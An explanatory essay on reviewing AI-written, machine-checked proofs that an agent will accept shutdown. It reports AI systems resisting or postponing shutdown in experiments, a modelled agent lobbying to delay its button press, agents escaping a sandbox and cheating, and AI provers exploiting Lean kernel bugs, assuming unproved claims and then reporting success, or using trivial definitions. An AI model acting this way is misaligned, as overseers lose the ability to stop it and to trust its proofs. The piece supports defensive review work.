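# Judging a machine-checked indifference or deference proof for an AI-proposed shutdown design

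## The shutdown problem and what a checked proof is about

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that stops when its operators want it to, doesn't interfere with their means of stopping it, and does useful work the rest of the time. Since about 2015, researchers have described the agent and its off switch mathematically, proposed an objective or decision rule for the agent (a shutdown design), and proved how an agent with that design would behave.

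Suppose that an AI system proposes a shutdown design and supplies a formal model (a mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings), a theorem that the modelled agent is indifferent to its off switch or defers to the person who holds it, and a proof file that a checking program accepts. Someone must now decide whether to build an agent on the design and rely on it to stop. Such theorems and AI-written proofs already exist separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a theorem about how an agent behaves toward its off switch, and AI systems now write checkable proofs in large numbers. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the proofs in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. The checking program establishes whether the proof is correct, but most of the work of judging the design is finding out whether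 the theorem applies to the agent that someone is going to switch on.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Some AI systems raise no shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent it, so people alone determine whether it stops. The problem arises when an agent has a goal, knows it can be shut down, and can influence whether that happens. Even without an instinct of self-preservation, such an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can do nothing more toward its goal once stopped.

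A toy agent with a button shows the arithmetic in three lines:

1. The agent either works, or first cuts the wire to its off button and then works.
2. A human presses the button with probability one half, and a press stops the agent unless it has cut the wire.
3. The agent scores 10 for a finished job, 9 for a finished job if it spent time on the wire, and 0 if it stops first.

An agent that maximizes its expected score will cut, because cutting scores 9 and working scores an average of 5 (half of 10). It does so even though the scoring rule has no explicit penalty for shutdown. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about almost any utility function, meaning a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes and whose expected value the agent maximizes. The agent can reach higher values if it keeps running. Raising the reward for stopping does not fix this.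 If stopping scored 20, an agent that could press its own button would press it, and one that could not reach the button might do something alarming so that a human would press it.

The strength of this argument is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Staying in operation may serve one of these goals without serving the whole set, so concluding that the agent will avoid shutdown requires premises about what the goals are and how much weight each has. Thorstad is criticizing the use of the shutdown problem in arguments about existential catastrophe, where this gap in the reasoning is widest because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

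Experiments with current models have had mixed results. Thorstad looks most closely at a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through a list of math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how the model should shut itself down. Confusion about the instructions may therefore explain much of the original resistance.

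Confusion explains less of the results in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave each model a tool for checking the operator's signature. Over 63,000 trials with seven models, the share of responses that refused, postponed or carried on working was 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of programming tasks and 1.4% on sessions from real developers. One model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7% on the harder task set. Some models verified the request and still did not stop. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, saying that its fix was ready but not yet submitted. Biyani and colleagues note that such stated reasons do not establish what drives the behavior. Still, one or two failures in a hundred is a poor record for an emergency stop, and a developer would understandably want a proof that rules out such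 failures.

### What a shutdown design has to achieve

Soares and colleagues list five desiderata for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. In plain words:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
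5. In all other respects the agent pursues its normal task as well as it can.

An agent can prevent the press by talking the operators out of it as well as by cutting wires. The clause on other agents is needed because an agent may write the software that runs a building site's heavy machinery, and stopping the agent achieves little if the machinery keeps running. The last clause rules out the trivial solution of an agent that does nothing.

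Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five desiderata. They also saw a tension among them, because keeping every offshoot stoppable takes time and effort that an agent focused on its normal task would spend elsewhere. Their broader notion, corrigibility, also requires the agent to refrain from deceiving its programmers and to repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it. Thornley works with a narrower problem that leaves offshoots out. Two theorems with similar labels can therefore cover different requirements. The theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* covers the first three desiderata and the fifth, for a single step of interaction.

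Even the complete list of desiderata may not capture everything the operators want, so a design can meet its specification in full and still fall short. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) proves that a safety layer satisfies all five desiderata and a sixth in a large class of modeled universes that contain no hostile forces. The same paper points to later work by Holtman with an agent that provably satisfies all of these desiderata and is still less corrigible than one would like.

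Many of the proposals belong to one of two families. One of these, utility indifference, corrects the agent's utility function so that the agent expects equal utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the toy example, the corrected agent receives, when stopped, the utility it would otherwise have expected, so cutting the wire would only lose it a point. The correction removes the motive to disable the button but gives the agent no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues found that the version they studied would not give up any utility, however little, to keep its offshoots stoppable.

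Off-switch deference is an agent's preference for leaving the choice between continuing and stopping to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard model. A robot can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is good for the human but does not know exactly what that is. If the human stops only harmful plans, the human's decision gives the robot useful information, so the robot does best to wait. This preference depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. A robot that is sure of its own estimate and expects the human to make mistakes may do better, by that estimate, to go ahead.

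### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people or AI systems write a theorem, its proof and every definition as code. The author rarely writes out each logical step. In Lean, the author can use commands called tactics ("simplify this", "split into cases"), which the software expands into a proof term, a complete record of the derivation in a small formal language. A separate core program, the kernel, then checks the proof term and accepts or rejects it.

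Lean's kernel is deliberately small. According to Lean's reference manual, it only checks proof terms, and because it checks the output of every tactic, a faulty tactic cannot by itself make a false theorem pass. *What is the kernel?*, a technical guide to Lean's checker, says the kernel is kept separate so that users can work in a rich and convenient system while having to trust only a minimal one. Kernels have had bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits one in Lean, but such errors are rare enough to treat as a separate and fairly tractable problem.

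This arrangement is very useful when the author is an AI system, because the kernel's verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how. Nobody has to trust the author's reasoning or even follow it, which helps because AI-written proofs can be tedious to read. Aryal found that 40% of the proofs from OpenAI's library would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

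The advantage covers only the proof. The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first. Suppose an AI system defines "resists shutdown" as "cuts the wire" and proves that its agent never resists shutdown. The kernel will accept the proof even if the agent can still glue the button in place. The English names in a Lean file don't affect the check, so the kernel would accept the same proof if the property were called "blue". The theorem's meaning therefore depends on its formal statement, including every definition beneath it, and here the AI system wrote all of that too.

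### The four parts of a formal model

Most of those definitions make up the formal model. It has four parts, all of which appear in the toy agent.

The world model consists of the states and events and the rules by which they change. In the toy, these are the wire (whole or cut), the button, the job, the agent (running or stopped), the rule that a press stops an agent whose wire is whole, and the probability of one half. The action set lists the agent's available moves, here "work" and "cut, then work". The causal structure specifies which variables can influence which others. In the toy, the agent's move affects the wire, and the wire and the press jointly affect whether the agent stops, but nothing the agent does changes the human's inclination to press. The utility representation is the function the agent maximizes, here the scores 10, 9 and 0.

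A change to any of these parts can change the theorem while the proof stays valid. Deleting "cut, then work" from the action set makes "the agent never cuts the wire" true of every agent, whatever it wants. A missing causal link is harder to notice. Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each one. Electric cars earn it 1 throughout. Without lobbying, the public presses the button after six steps, but the agent can give up one car in ten to lobby for a later date. In the simulations, it obeyed the button once pressed but used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press. A model without the link from the agent to public opinion would leave out this lobbying and show the agent as perfectly obedient.

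Published models make these choices very differently. Thornley's agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and these options differ only in how likely they make the press. Holtman's action set contains every sequence of commands the agent could send to any device that might exist. This set leaves nothing out, but the model then depends entirely on rules for what each command would bring about, which nobody can write down for a real office or data center. The models also differ in what their probabilities mean. In Thornley's model they are the agent's own beliefs, so the theorems describe what an agent will do given its expectations, whether or not those are correct.

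### Four conditions that a checked proof depends on

A proof, if it applies, is still worth far more than a run of tests. As Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, "the system never does the forbidden thing" is a statement about all inputs and all lengths of run (logicians class it as Π₁), so no finite list of passed tests can establish it. A proof can, usually by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that no step destroys, and that rules out the forbidden event. For a toy agent that no longer has a motive to cut the wire, the invariant is "the wire is whole". The proof covers every run by showing that the wire is whole at the start, that no move the agent would choose breaks it, and that pressing the button stops the agent while the wire is whole.

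The guarantee applies to the deployed system only if four conditions hold, and according to Kang and Kim, the proof depends on all four without establishing any of them.

The checker must be sound, meaning it accepts only real derivations. Otherwise it may accept a file that contains no proof. One way to address this condition is to run the proof file through an independent checker.

The theory used for the proof must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the agent cuts the wire and that it does not. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust is always required. Consistency also guarantees that a proved statement is true only if the statement is Π₁. A theorem about all real-valued utility functions is not Π₁, so it needs a theory that proves only truths. This is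 a modest worry for Lean's standard logic, because every other Lean proof shares it. However, an author can add axioms to a file, and one bad axiom is enough to make the theory unreliable, so the check of the proof file includes listing the axioms that the theorem uses.

The formal definitions must match what people mean by accepting shutdown, and the wire-only definition of resistance does not. Reviewers can check this in general by reading the theorem and its definitions. The specialized forms of this check are auditing the utility function in an indifference proof and auditing the modeled human in a deference proof.

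Last, the model must fit the deployed system. A theorem about the toy agent applies to a machine only if the machine can do nothing that the toy agent cannot. Kang and Kim regard this condition as what separates security from pure mathematics, where the objects of a proof are not deployed. Their example is the OpenAI sandbox that agents escaped in July 2026 through a component that could do more than its testers had assumed. A valid proof about the assumed version would not have prevented the escape. No derivation inside the model can reveal such a mismatch, so someone has to compare the model's states, actions and causal links with the deployed environment, and the modeled human in a deference proof with the people who will hold the switch.

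This condition also requires the trained agent to match the modeled agent, which is probably the hardest part. A sandbox is ordinary software whose code an engineer can read. A shutdown theorem, however, typically concerns an ideal agent that maximizes a stated function, while developers produce today's most capable systems by deep learning. Thornley describes deep learning as an enormous automated process of trial and error that leaves even its overseers with little idea of what goes on inside. Comparing the trained system with the theorem's agent is therefore a separate check.

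*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a proof that depends on how the trained system behaves. The paper proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down and placing the shutdown button outside an inner sandbox. An AI able to break out would then press the button, warning people before anyone builds a stronger one. The paper sketches a proof but adds that one still has to worry whether the AI correctly pursues its goal. One of the proof's stated assumptions is that a sufficiently capable AI with this goal will break out and press the button at once. Only evidence about the trained system could support that assumption.

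## Checking the proof file

The proof file is the easiest part of a submission to judge, because software can do most of the checking. How much checking it needs depends on who wrote it. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user, exploit bugs or attack the computer. AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed count as malicious under this definition, although this is not an accusation against any particular AI system. The reviewer should therefore choose checks that would still work if the author did cheat.

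### The steps and what each one catches

Suppose the file claims to prove that a redesigned version of the toy agent never cuts its wire. A reviewer using Lean would take these steps:

1. Write the theorem and its definitions in a separate, trusted file, with the proof left blank. Do this before compiling anything from the submission, because compiling it could tamper with the trusted file.
2. Rebuild the submission from source in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch. The rebuild catches failed tactics and unfinished goals in the theorem. The sandbox protects the reviewer's computer, since Lean tactics are programs that can do anything when they run.
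3. Compare the submitted theorem with the trusted one, including every definition that the statement uses. This catches a changed theorem, a weakened definition of "cut", or a redefined symbol that makes a different statement look the same on screen.
4. List the axioms that the proof uses. Lean has three standard ones: statements that imply each other are equal, a rule for grouping equivalent objects, and the axiom of choice. The list exposes any axiom the author added. It also exposes unfinished steps buried in earlier lemmas, because Lean turns its placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, into an axiom.
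5. Look for commands that bypass the kernel, such as the option `debug.skipKernelTC`, and then replay all the stored proofs through the kernel. A text search finds the obvious cases. Replaying also catches a program that used low-level functions to add a theorem without a check.
6. Repeat the check with a kernel that other people wrote, which can catch bugs in the official one.

A tool called comparator automates most of this. The reviewer supplies the trusted file, the theorem's name and a list of permitted axioms, according to *Comparator* on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The tool builds both files in a sandbox, exports them to a plain format, compares the statements, checks the axioms and replays the proof. It avoids loading Lean's compiled files, which go straight into the checking program's memory and could carry an attack. The second kernel, nanoda, is optional and is off in the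 sample configuration, so anyone who reports that a proof "passed comparator" should say which kernels ran. The Lean manual recommends comparator only for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and a proof that might justify switching on a powerful agent is surely high-risk too.

Lean can settle a calculation by running compiled code and having the kernel accept the result without checking it, which adds the compiler and much library code to the software that must be correct. According to the manual, the axiom list for such a proof includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, but Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for a proof-checking service, reports that Lean 4.29 and later use different names, which can vary by theorem. A reviewer who searches for the old name would miss these, so it is safer to reject any axiom outside the standard three. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users,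 also advised against building a checker on Lean's own axiom-listing command, since it is user-interface code and may have bugs.

Writing the trusted file is harder for a shutdown design than for a famous conjecture, because the submission includes the design itself. Suppose the reviewer asks for "a utility function that makes the agent indifferent to its button" and leaves the AI system to fill in the function. A function that scores every outcome 0 would meet the request, with a one-line proof, but it would make the agent indifferent to everything else too. Comparator would confirm only that the function has the right type, passes the kernel and uses permitted axioms. Reservoir warns that people can game many such blanks, and gives the example of a challenge that asks for "true" or "false" as the answer to the Riemann hypothesis. A solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that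 it is equivalent to itself. The reviewer should therefore read the submitted definitions first and copy the approved versions into the trusted file, so that they cannot change afterwards.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

All of these checks rely on Lean's kernel to reject invalid proofs, but in the summer of 2026 people found several bugs that let it accept them. The bugs described here all allowed a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition. With such a proof, a file could "prove" anything about an agent and its off switch.

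Lean 4.32.1, released on July 22, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted by more direct means, and the bug did not affect comparator.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a gap in how Lean's kernel handled certain nested data types. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported it. The Lean Language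 Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even against comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, so the two kernels would both have accepted the same false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a further soundness bug that affected comparator's users.

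Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more bugs, which he had found using the company's internal models. The fixes came out on August 21, in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes all three:

- The kernel often tests whether two expressions are equal, and it stored the positive answers. After matching A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, even where a direct test of A against C would have failed. The result depended on the order of the tests, and a crafted file used this to derive `False`.
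- Lean treats all proofs of one proposition as interchangeable, so the kernel has to stop a file from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, a proof containing 0 and another containing 1 would make 0 equal to 1. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not, and this safeguard did not apply.
- Lean counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. A file could push the count past its maximum and corrupt the object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could extend this into a proof of `False`.

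According to the release notes, all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to a mathematician checking their own work. The risk is greater with an AI prover under pressure to succeed. Kang and Kim describe a loop in which the prover proposes candidates, a checker tests them, and whatever passes is kept. If the theorem is false or very hard to prove and the kernel has a bug the prover can find, the loop can end with an exploit instead of a proof. This can happen without any wish to deceive if the AI system is rewarded for passing. Systems that can write long formal proofs can also find kernel bugs. After Selsam reported the problem with stored answers, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from it. Kang and Kim also recount OpenAI's finding that most of the agents in the July 2026 sandbox escape had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating.

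The same ability helps defenders, since AI testing found several of these bugs and the developers fixed them quickly. A pass depends on the version of the checker, so if an older version of Lean accepted a proof, a reviewer needs to check it again on a release that has the fixes.

### What independent checkers add

An independent checker reads the exported proof and applies Lean's rules with its own code. This helps only if the checker does not share the official kernel's mistakes. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, caught both exploits of the stored-answers bug. The memory bug did not affect it because it does not run on Lean's runtime, but it accepted the bogus proof that extracted data from a proposition. Lean's developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug, but it is written in Lean, so a reviewer cannot count on it to avoid memory bugs in Lean's runtime.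 Running both checkers would have covered all three of Selsam's bugs.

A public scoreboard, Lean Kernel Arena, tests proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In the round under way in late November 2026, 15 of 36 entries rejected all 97 invalid proofs, including nanoda, lean4lean and version 4.35.0 of the official kernel. Some of the others accepted invalid proofs, so being independent doesn't guarantee that a checker is reliable. Computing time is no reason to skip the extra check, since nanoda took about 16 minutes on the whole of mathlib, compared with 34 for the official kernel. A perfect score is still limited evidence, because the tests contain only tricks that someone has already thought of.

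### Two audits of proof files

ProsaBuddy is an AI agent system that writes Rocq proofs about real-time scheduling, where software must meet strict deadlines. In *ProsaBuddy*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) do not accept the agent's claim to have proved a lemma, or a successful compilation, as evidence of a proof, because the agent might have changed the lemma, weakened a definition or added an axiom. A separate audit must confirm that the lemma is unchanged and that the proof establishes it.

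Much of the protection comes from limiting what the agent can do. The agent works in a sandbox with read-only libraries, so it can use their definitions but cannot edit or recompile them. A list of permitted commands allows proof steps and queries. It forbids adding axioms, definitions, notation or imports, and even ending the current proof or starting another. Automatic control is valuable here because, according to Liu and colleagues, a complete lemma in this field, with its definitions and assumptions, often runs to several hundred lines, and a human reader could easily miss one altered line. The same rules would suit a shutdown proof only after the reviewer has approved the design, because an AI system proposing a design has to write new definitions.

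*Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* (2026) builds the axiom check into the project. It formalizes the stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The main theorem says that if players commit through a verified mechanism, declaring "cooperate" is never worse than the alternative, whatever the others do. The project has 56 declarations (definitions and theorems), and an automatic test records which axioms each one uses. If a later edit adds a new axiom or a `sorry`, the build fails. This is particularly useful when an AI system keeps revising a file after the first review.

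The theorem also assumes that a player's declaration reflects what the player really intends, which no proof can establish. The project states this assumption in one marked place, with an example that satisfies it and another that does not. The failing example shows that the assumption rules something out. An off-switch proof could present its assumptions about the human in the same way, with one modeled human who stops only harmful plans and another who sometimes stops good ones.

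### The nearest existing proof

No machine-checked proof of an indifference or off-switch theorem appears to have been public as of autumn 2026, although one could easily sit unnoticed in a code repository. The nearest relative is a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result from 1944 about when a utility function can describe someone's preferences. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, considers lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes, and a decision maker who ranks them. The ranking must satisfy four conditions:

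- The decision maker can compare any two lotteries.
- If they rank p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, they rank p at least as high as r.
- If q lies between a better lottery and a worse one, some mixture of those two is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

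The theorem says that the decision maker then ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Li presents this work as a rigorous foundation for applications including AI alignment and argues that it helps people build systems that provably follow principles of rational choice. It may, but an agent can be rational in this sense and still resist shutdown. The theorem doesn't include a shutdown button or a human, and it doesn't limit what the agent wants. The toy agent that cuts its wire satisfies all four conditions. The proof could supply a useful lemma for an indifference theorem, since those theorems concern agents with utility functions, but it isn't evidence that any agent will accept being switched off.

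It also shows a limit of the axiom check. Li calls the four conditions axioms, as economists do, but in the Lean code they are part of the definition of a preference relation. Lean's axiom list does not include assumptions built into definitions. An AI system could put "the human never makes a mistake" into the definition of a human and still produce a clean list.

If a proof file passes every check and the checking software worked correctly, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the trusted file. For the redesigned toy agent, the reviewer would know that an agent with exactly these moves, these scores and this button never cuts its wire.

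## Reading the theorem and its definitions

A theorem can pass every check on the proof file and still be useless to the person deciding whether to build the agent. That person also has to read the theorem and all the definitions it depends on, and work out which agents it rules out.

Shutdown theorems tend to have the same shape. For every agent, if the agent follows the design and certain assumptions hold, then the agent has some property, such as never cutting its wire. Writing a for the agent, D for the design, H for the assumptions and P for the property:

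∀a: D(a) ∧ H → P(a)

### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

The property may contain a vacuous clause, meaning one that is true of every possible agent. For example, a stopped agent in the toy model makes no moves, so even the original wire-cutting agent satisfies "once stopped, the agent does not cut the wire". A reviewer can test a clause by deleting D and H and trying to prove it for all agents. If the proof still works, the clause rules out no agents and holds regardless of the design. Each clause needs its own test, because a property can contain both vacuous and substantial clauses. A clause about preserving the switch, like the one in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, is an obvious candidate for this test.

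The assumptions may contradict each other. Suppose H includes "the human presses with probability one half, whatever the agent does" and "the human always presses if the agent reaches for the wire". These cannot both hold if reaching for the wire is a possible move, and H then implies any conclusion, including the theorem's. The reviewer can check for this by trying to prove H false. A failed attempt does not show that H is consistent, so the reviewer should also ask for one concrete agent, human and button that satisfy D and H together. If that example works only because the human never presses, the assumptions are consistent, but the theorem may not apply to the cases that matter.

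The property may be too weak. For example, "After a press, the agent eventually stops" rules out an agent that never stops, but allows one that first spends ten years finishing its project. Kimi K3, the model that confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, would also satisfy this property if it eventually stopped. Reviewers can check for this weakness by describing a bad agent and seeing whether it satisfies the property.

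Finally, a definition may differ from the concept it is named after. Suppose a proof defines not resisting shutdown as "the agent does nothing that makes a press of the shutdown button less likely." An agent that repairs an overheating motor before the operators need to stop it would violate this definition, because the repair makes a press less likely. Proving too strong a property is not dangerous in itself, but a design that achieves it has probably given up something useful, in this case maintenance. The same definition is also too weak, because it lets the agent press its own button. A reviewer therefore needs to test every definition by looking for good agents that violate it and bad agents that satisfy it.

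### What AI-written specifications leave out

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) applied tests like these to hundreds of software specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do. They used 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received a report and the project's code, and had to write a specification and a program that provably met it. Three AI auditors then looked for buggy programs that satisfied the specification and for correct behavior that violated it, and ran candidate programs through the verifier. A specification passed if most of the auditors accepted it on all five of the study's criteria.

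The auditors rejected 54.0% of the specifications written for Nagini (a verifier for Python), 40.0% of those for Velvet (a verification system built on Lean), and 38.6% of those in plain Lean. The most common fault, at 37.2% to 52.2%, was that the specification left out part of the task. For example, it might describe one function correctly when the problem also required changes to two others. Correct behavior would violate the specification in 11.2% to 15.6% of cases, and buggy programs satisfied it in 2.8% to 5.6%.

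The wire-only definition of resistance has the same fault, because it leaves out the button, the operators and the software that the agent writes. A bad-agent test inside the formal model would not expose this, because nobody can define an agent that glues the button in place if the model doesn't include glue. The reviewer should list bad agents in plain English before reading the AI system's definitions, then check whether the model can represent each one.

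The auditors were language models, so Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence, not proof. It's also hard to say whether the failure rate would be higher or lower for shutdown designs than for software repairs. A shutdown theorem may be shorter than the specification for a large repair, but "accepts shutdown" is a vaguer goal than most problem reports.

A separate part of the study suggests that a patch's success in tests is weak evidence that the specification written with it is correct. Claude wrote a specification and a patch for the original code, and the auditors judged the specification without seeing the patch. They rejected 92.3% of the specifications whose patches failed the project's hidden tests, but also 50.5% of those whose patches passed. Claude solved no more problems when it wrote its own specification than when it worked unaided, but the share it solved rose from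 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2% when the researchers supplied a correct one. This is a good reason for the reviewer to write down the required property before asking an AI system for a design.

Ma and colleagues built those correct specifications using two mechanical checks that a shutdown reviewer could also use. The first checks that the original, buggy program fails the specification. The second changes the correct program one operator at a time and checks that nearly all the altered versions fail. For the toy agent, the theorem should fail for the original wire-cutter and for a version of the new agent whose decision rule has a "greater than" flipped to "less than". If the proof still works after that flip, the theorem doesn't depend on the decision rule it is meant to justify.

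### Errors that survive human review

People also find specifications hard to write. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who spent twelve years mainly on formal methods, disputes an older claim that the mathematics of specification is easy. He notes that a subtle flaw in a definition or theorem statement can make a result false as stated, and that people sometimes discover this after much of the proof is in place.

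*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports such flaws in its own benchmark of 43 Lean projects, even though the researchers had reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand. They then let AI agents submit proofs that the benchmark was wrong. An agent could prove that the supplied program violated a specification, that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications were each satisfiable but could not all hold together. These proofs exposed 38 defective specifications, about 1.4% of the total, across nine projects, and the researchers repaired them all.

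One contradiction involved Base64, a common way of writing data as text. One specification required the program to accept "=" as padding, but another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character order, which includes "=". Both rules look sensible, and manual review had missed the conflict, but an AI agent proved it in one line.

In another project, three specifications about sorted lists covered every possible way of comparing items, including one that always gives the same answer. The specifications were unsatisfiable until the researchers required comparisons to behave sensibly. A shutdown theorem about "any preference the agent might have" could fail the same way if it covers an agent that prefers working to stopping and also stopping to working.

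The repairs needed checking as well. The first fix for four specifications about very long strings of bits was wrong, and a second AI auditor caught it. The researchers then proved that each repaired specification in that project held for the supplied program, which was better evidence than showing that the old counterexamples no longer worked. Using two auditors helped modestly. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 found by both.

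The 1.4% is not comparable with the much higher rejection rates from Ma and colleagues, because people had already reviewed the Vero specifications and an agent could flag a defect only by proving something false. This method would miss a consistent specification with the wrong requirements, a limit that Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

### Definitions that make the theorem trivial

Ye and colleagues also screen for definitions that make a proof trivial without adding axioms. An AI system can redefine "≤" for a type of number so that it holds between every pair. If the scores in a shutdown proof have that type, "cutting the wire scores no more than leaving it alone" is true whatever the scores are. The reviewer must therefore check which definition of "≤" Lean is using.

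An AI agent used a subtler trick while the benchmark was being developed. It had to write a program that finds the cost of the cheapest route through a network. For the proof, it defined the answer as whatever the lowest cost is, which made the optimality theorem true by definition. It then attached a real route-finding algorithm for the program to use when it ran. The algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks in a test, so testing would not have exposed the trick. Strengthening the specification would not have helped either, because the definition picks out whatever satisfies the specification.

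In a shutdown submission, an AI system could define its agent's policy as "a policy that does the task and never resists shutdown". Once it has shown that such a policy exists in the model, the standard axiom of choice lets it pick one, and the theorem follows. The proof would pass the checker, but nobody would know how to build the agent. The reviewer can detect this by asking how the definition determines the agent's move in a particular situation. The submission contains no design if the only answer is "whichever move satisfies the theorem".

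Honest definitions can mislead too, especially when they borrow an everyday word. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in small grid worlds to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's "Usefulness" as follows:

Usefulness = the sum, over each length of run, of (probability of that length) × (coins expected in runs of that length ÷ the most that any policy could expect)

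Suppose an agent can reach one coin in two moves and 100 coins in five. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 100 coins, an agent that runs for two or five moves with equal probability averages 50.5, and an agent that always stops after two moves collects one. All three have a Usefulness of 1, the maximum, so a reader who saw only "maximally useful" in a theorem could badly misjudge what the agent would achieve. Cullen and colleagues say themselves that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, and there are good reasons not to reward an agent for delaying its shutdown.

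### Trying the definitions on known cases

A practical way to catch such misunderstandings is to apply each definition to cases with known answers. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used such tests while AI coding agents wrote a collection of security software. An automatic prover accepted all 49,280 proof obligations for the collection (the individual claims it had to establish), but several programs had still been wrong.

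One of them implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that is designed to withstand quantum computers and comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. The proofs and the published test cases for the smallest size passed, and only the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but his own summary of the collection lists FrodoKEM as proved only to be free of run-time errors, such as reading outside a block of memory. The proved property was therefore too weak to establish that the code followed the FrodoKEM standard, even on a mistaken reading of it.

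A second program implemented SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two inputs when computing the encryption keys, and again the proofs passed. When the program connected to an independent version of SSH, the connection appeared normal, but the first encrypted message failed. Nobody had specified how the program should compute the keys, so no proof covered that step.

For a shutdown theorem, the reviewer could take a few simple agents and check whether the formal definition counts each one as resisting. It should count an agent that cuts the wire or glues the button, but not one that keeps working with its wire intact. The operators have to decide whether a crane controller is resisting if it takes a minute to lower its load before stopping. The definition depends on their answer, and it is better to discover this before building the agent. The FrodoKEM error also shows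 why the smallest cases are not enough. A definition that works for one button and one decision may fail when there are two buttons, or when the agent can act again after the button is pressed.

The reviewer should choose these cases. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. His agents also weakened what had to be proved when they could not prove it. In an early attempt at another encryption scheme, the agent had the prover assume the claims it could not prove and then reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent later excluded parts of the code from proof instead. In Lean, an AI system could add another assumption to the theorem, and the axiom list would not show it.

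### Recording who has read the statement

A submission should record who did this reading, because so much depends on it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026 with Lean proofs, is a partial model. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file in the release lists twelve main results, with the name and location of each Lean theorem and the axioms it uses. Anyone checking the translation into Lean can start from twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed".

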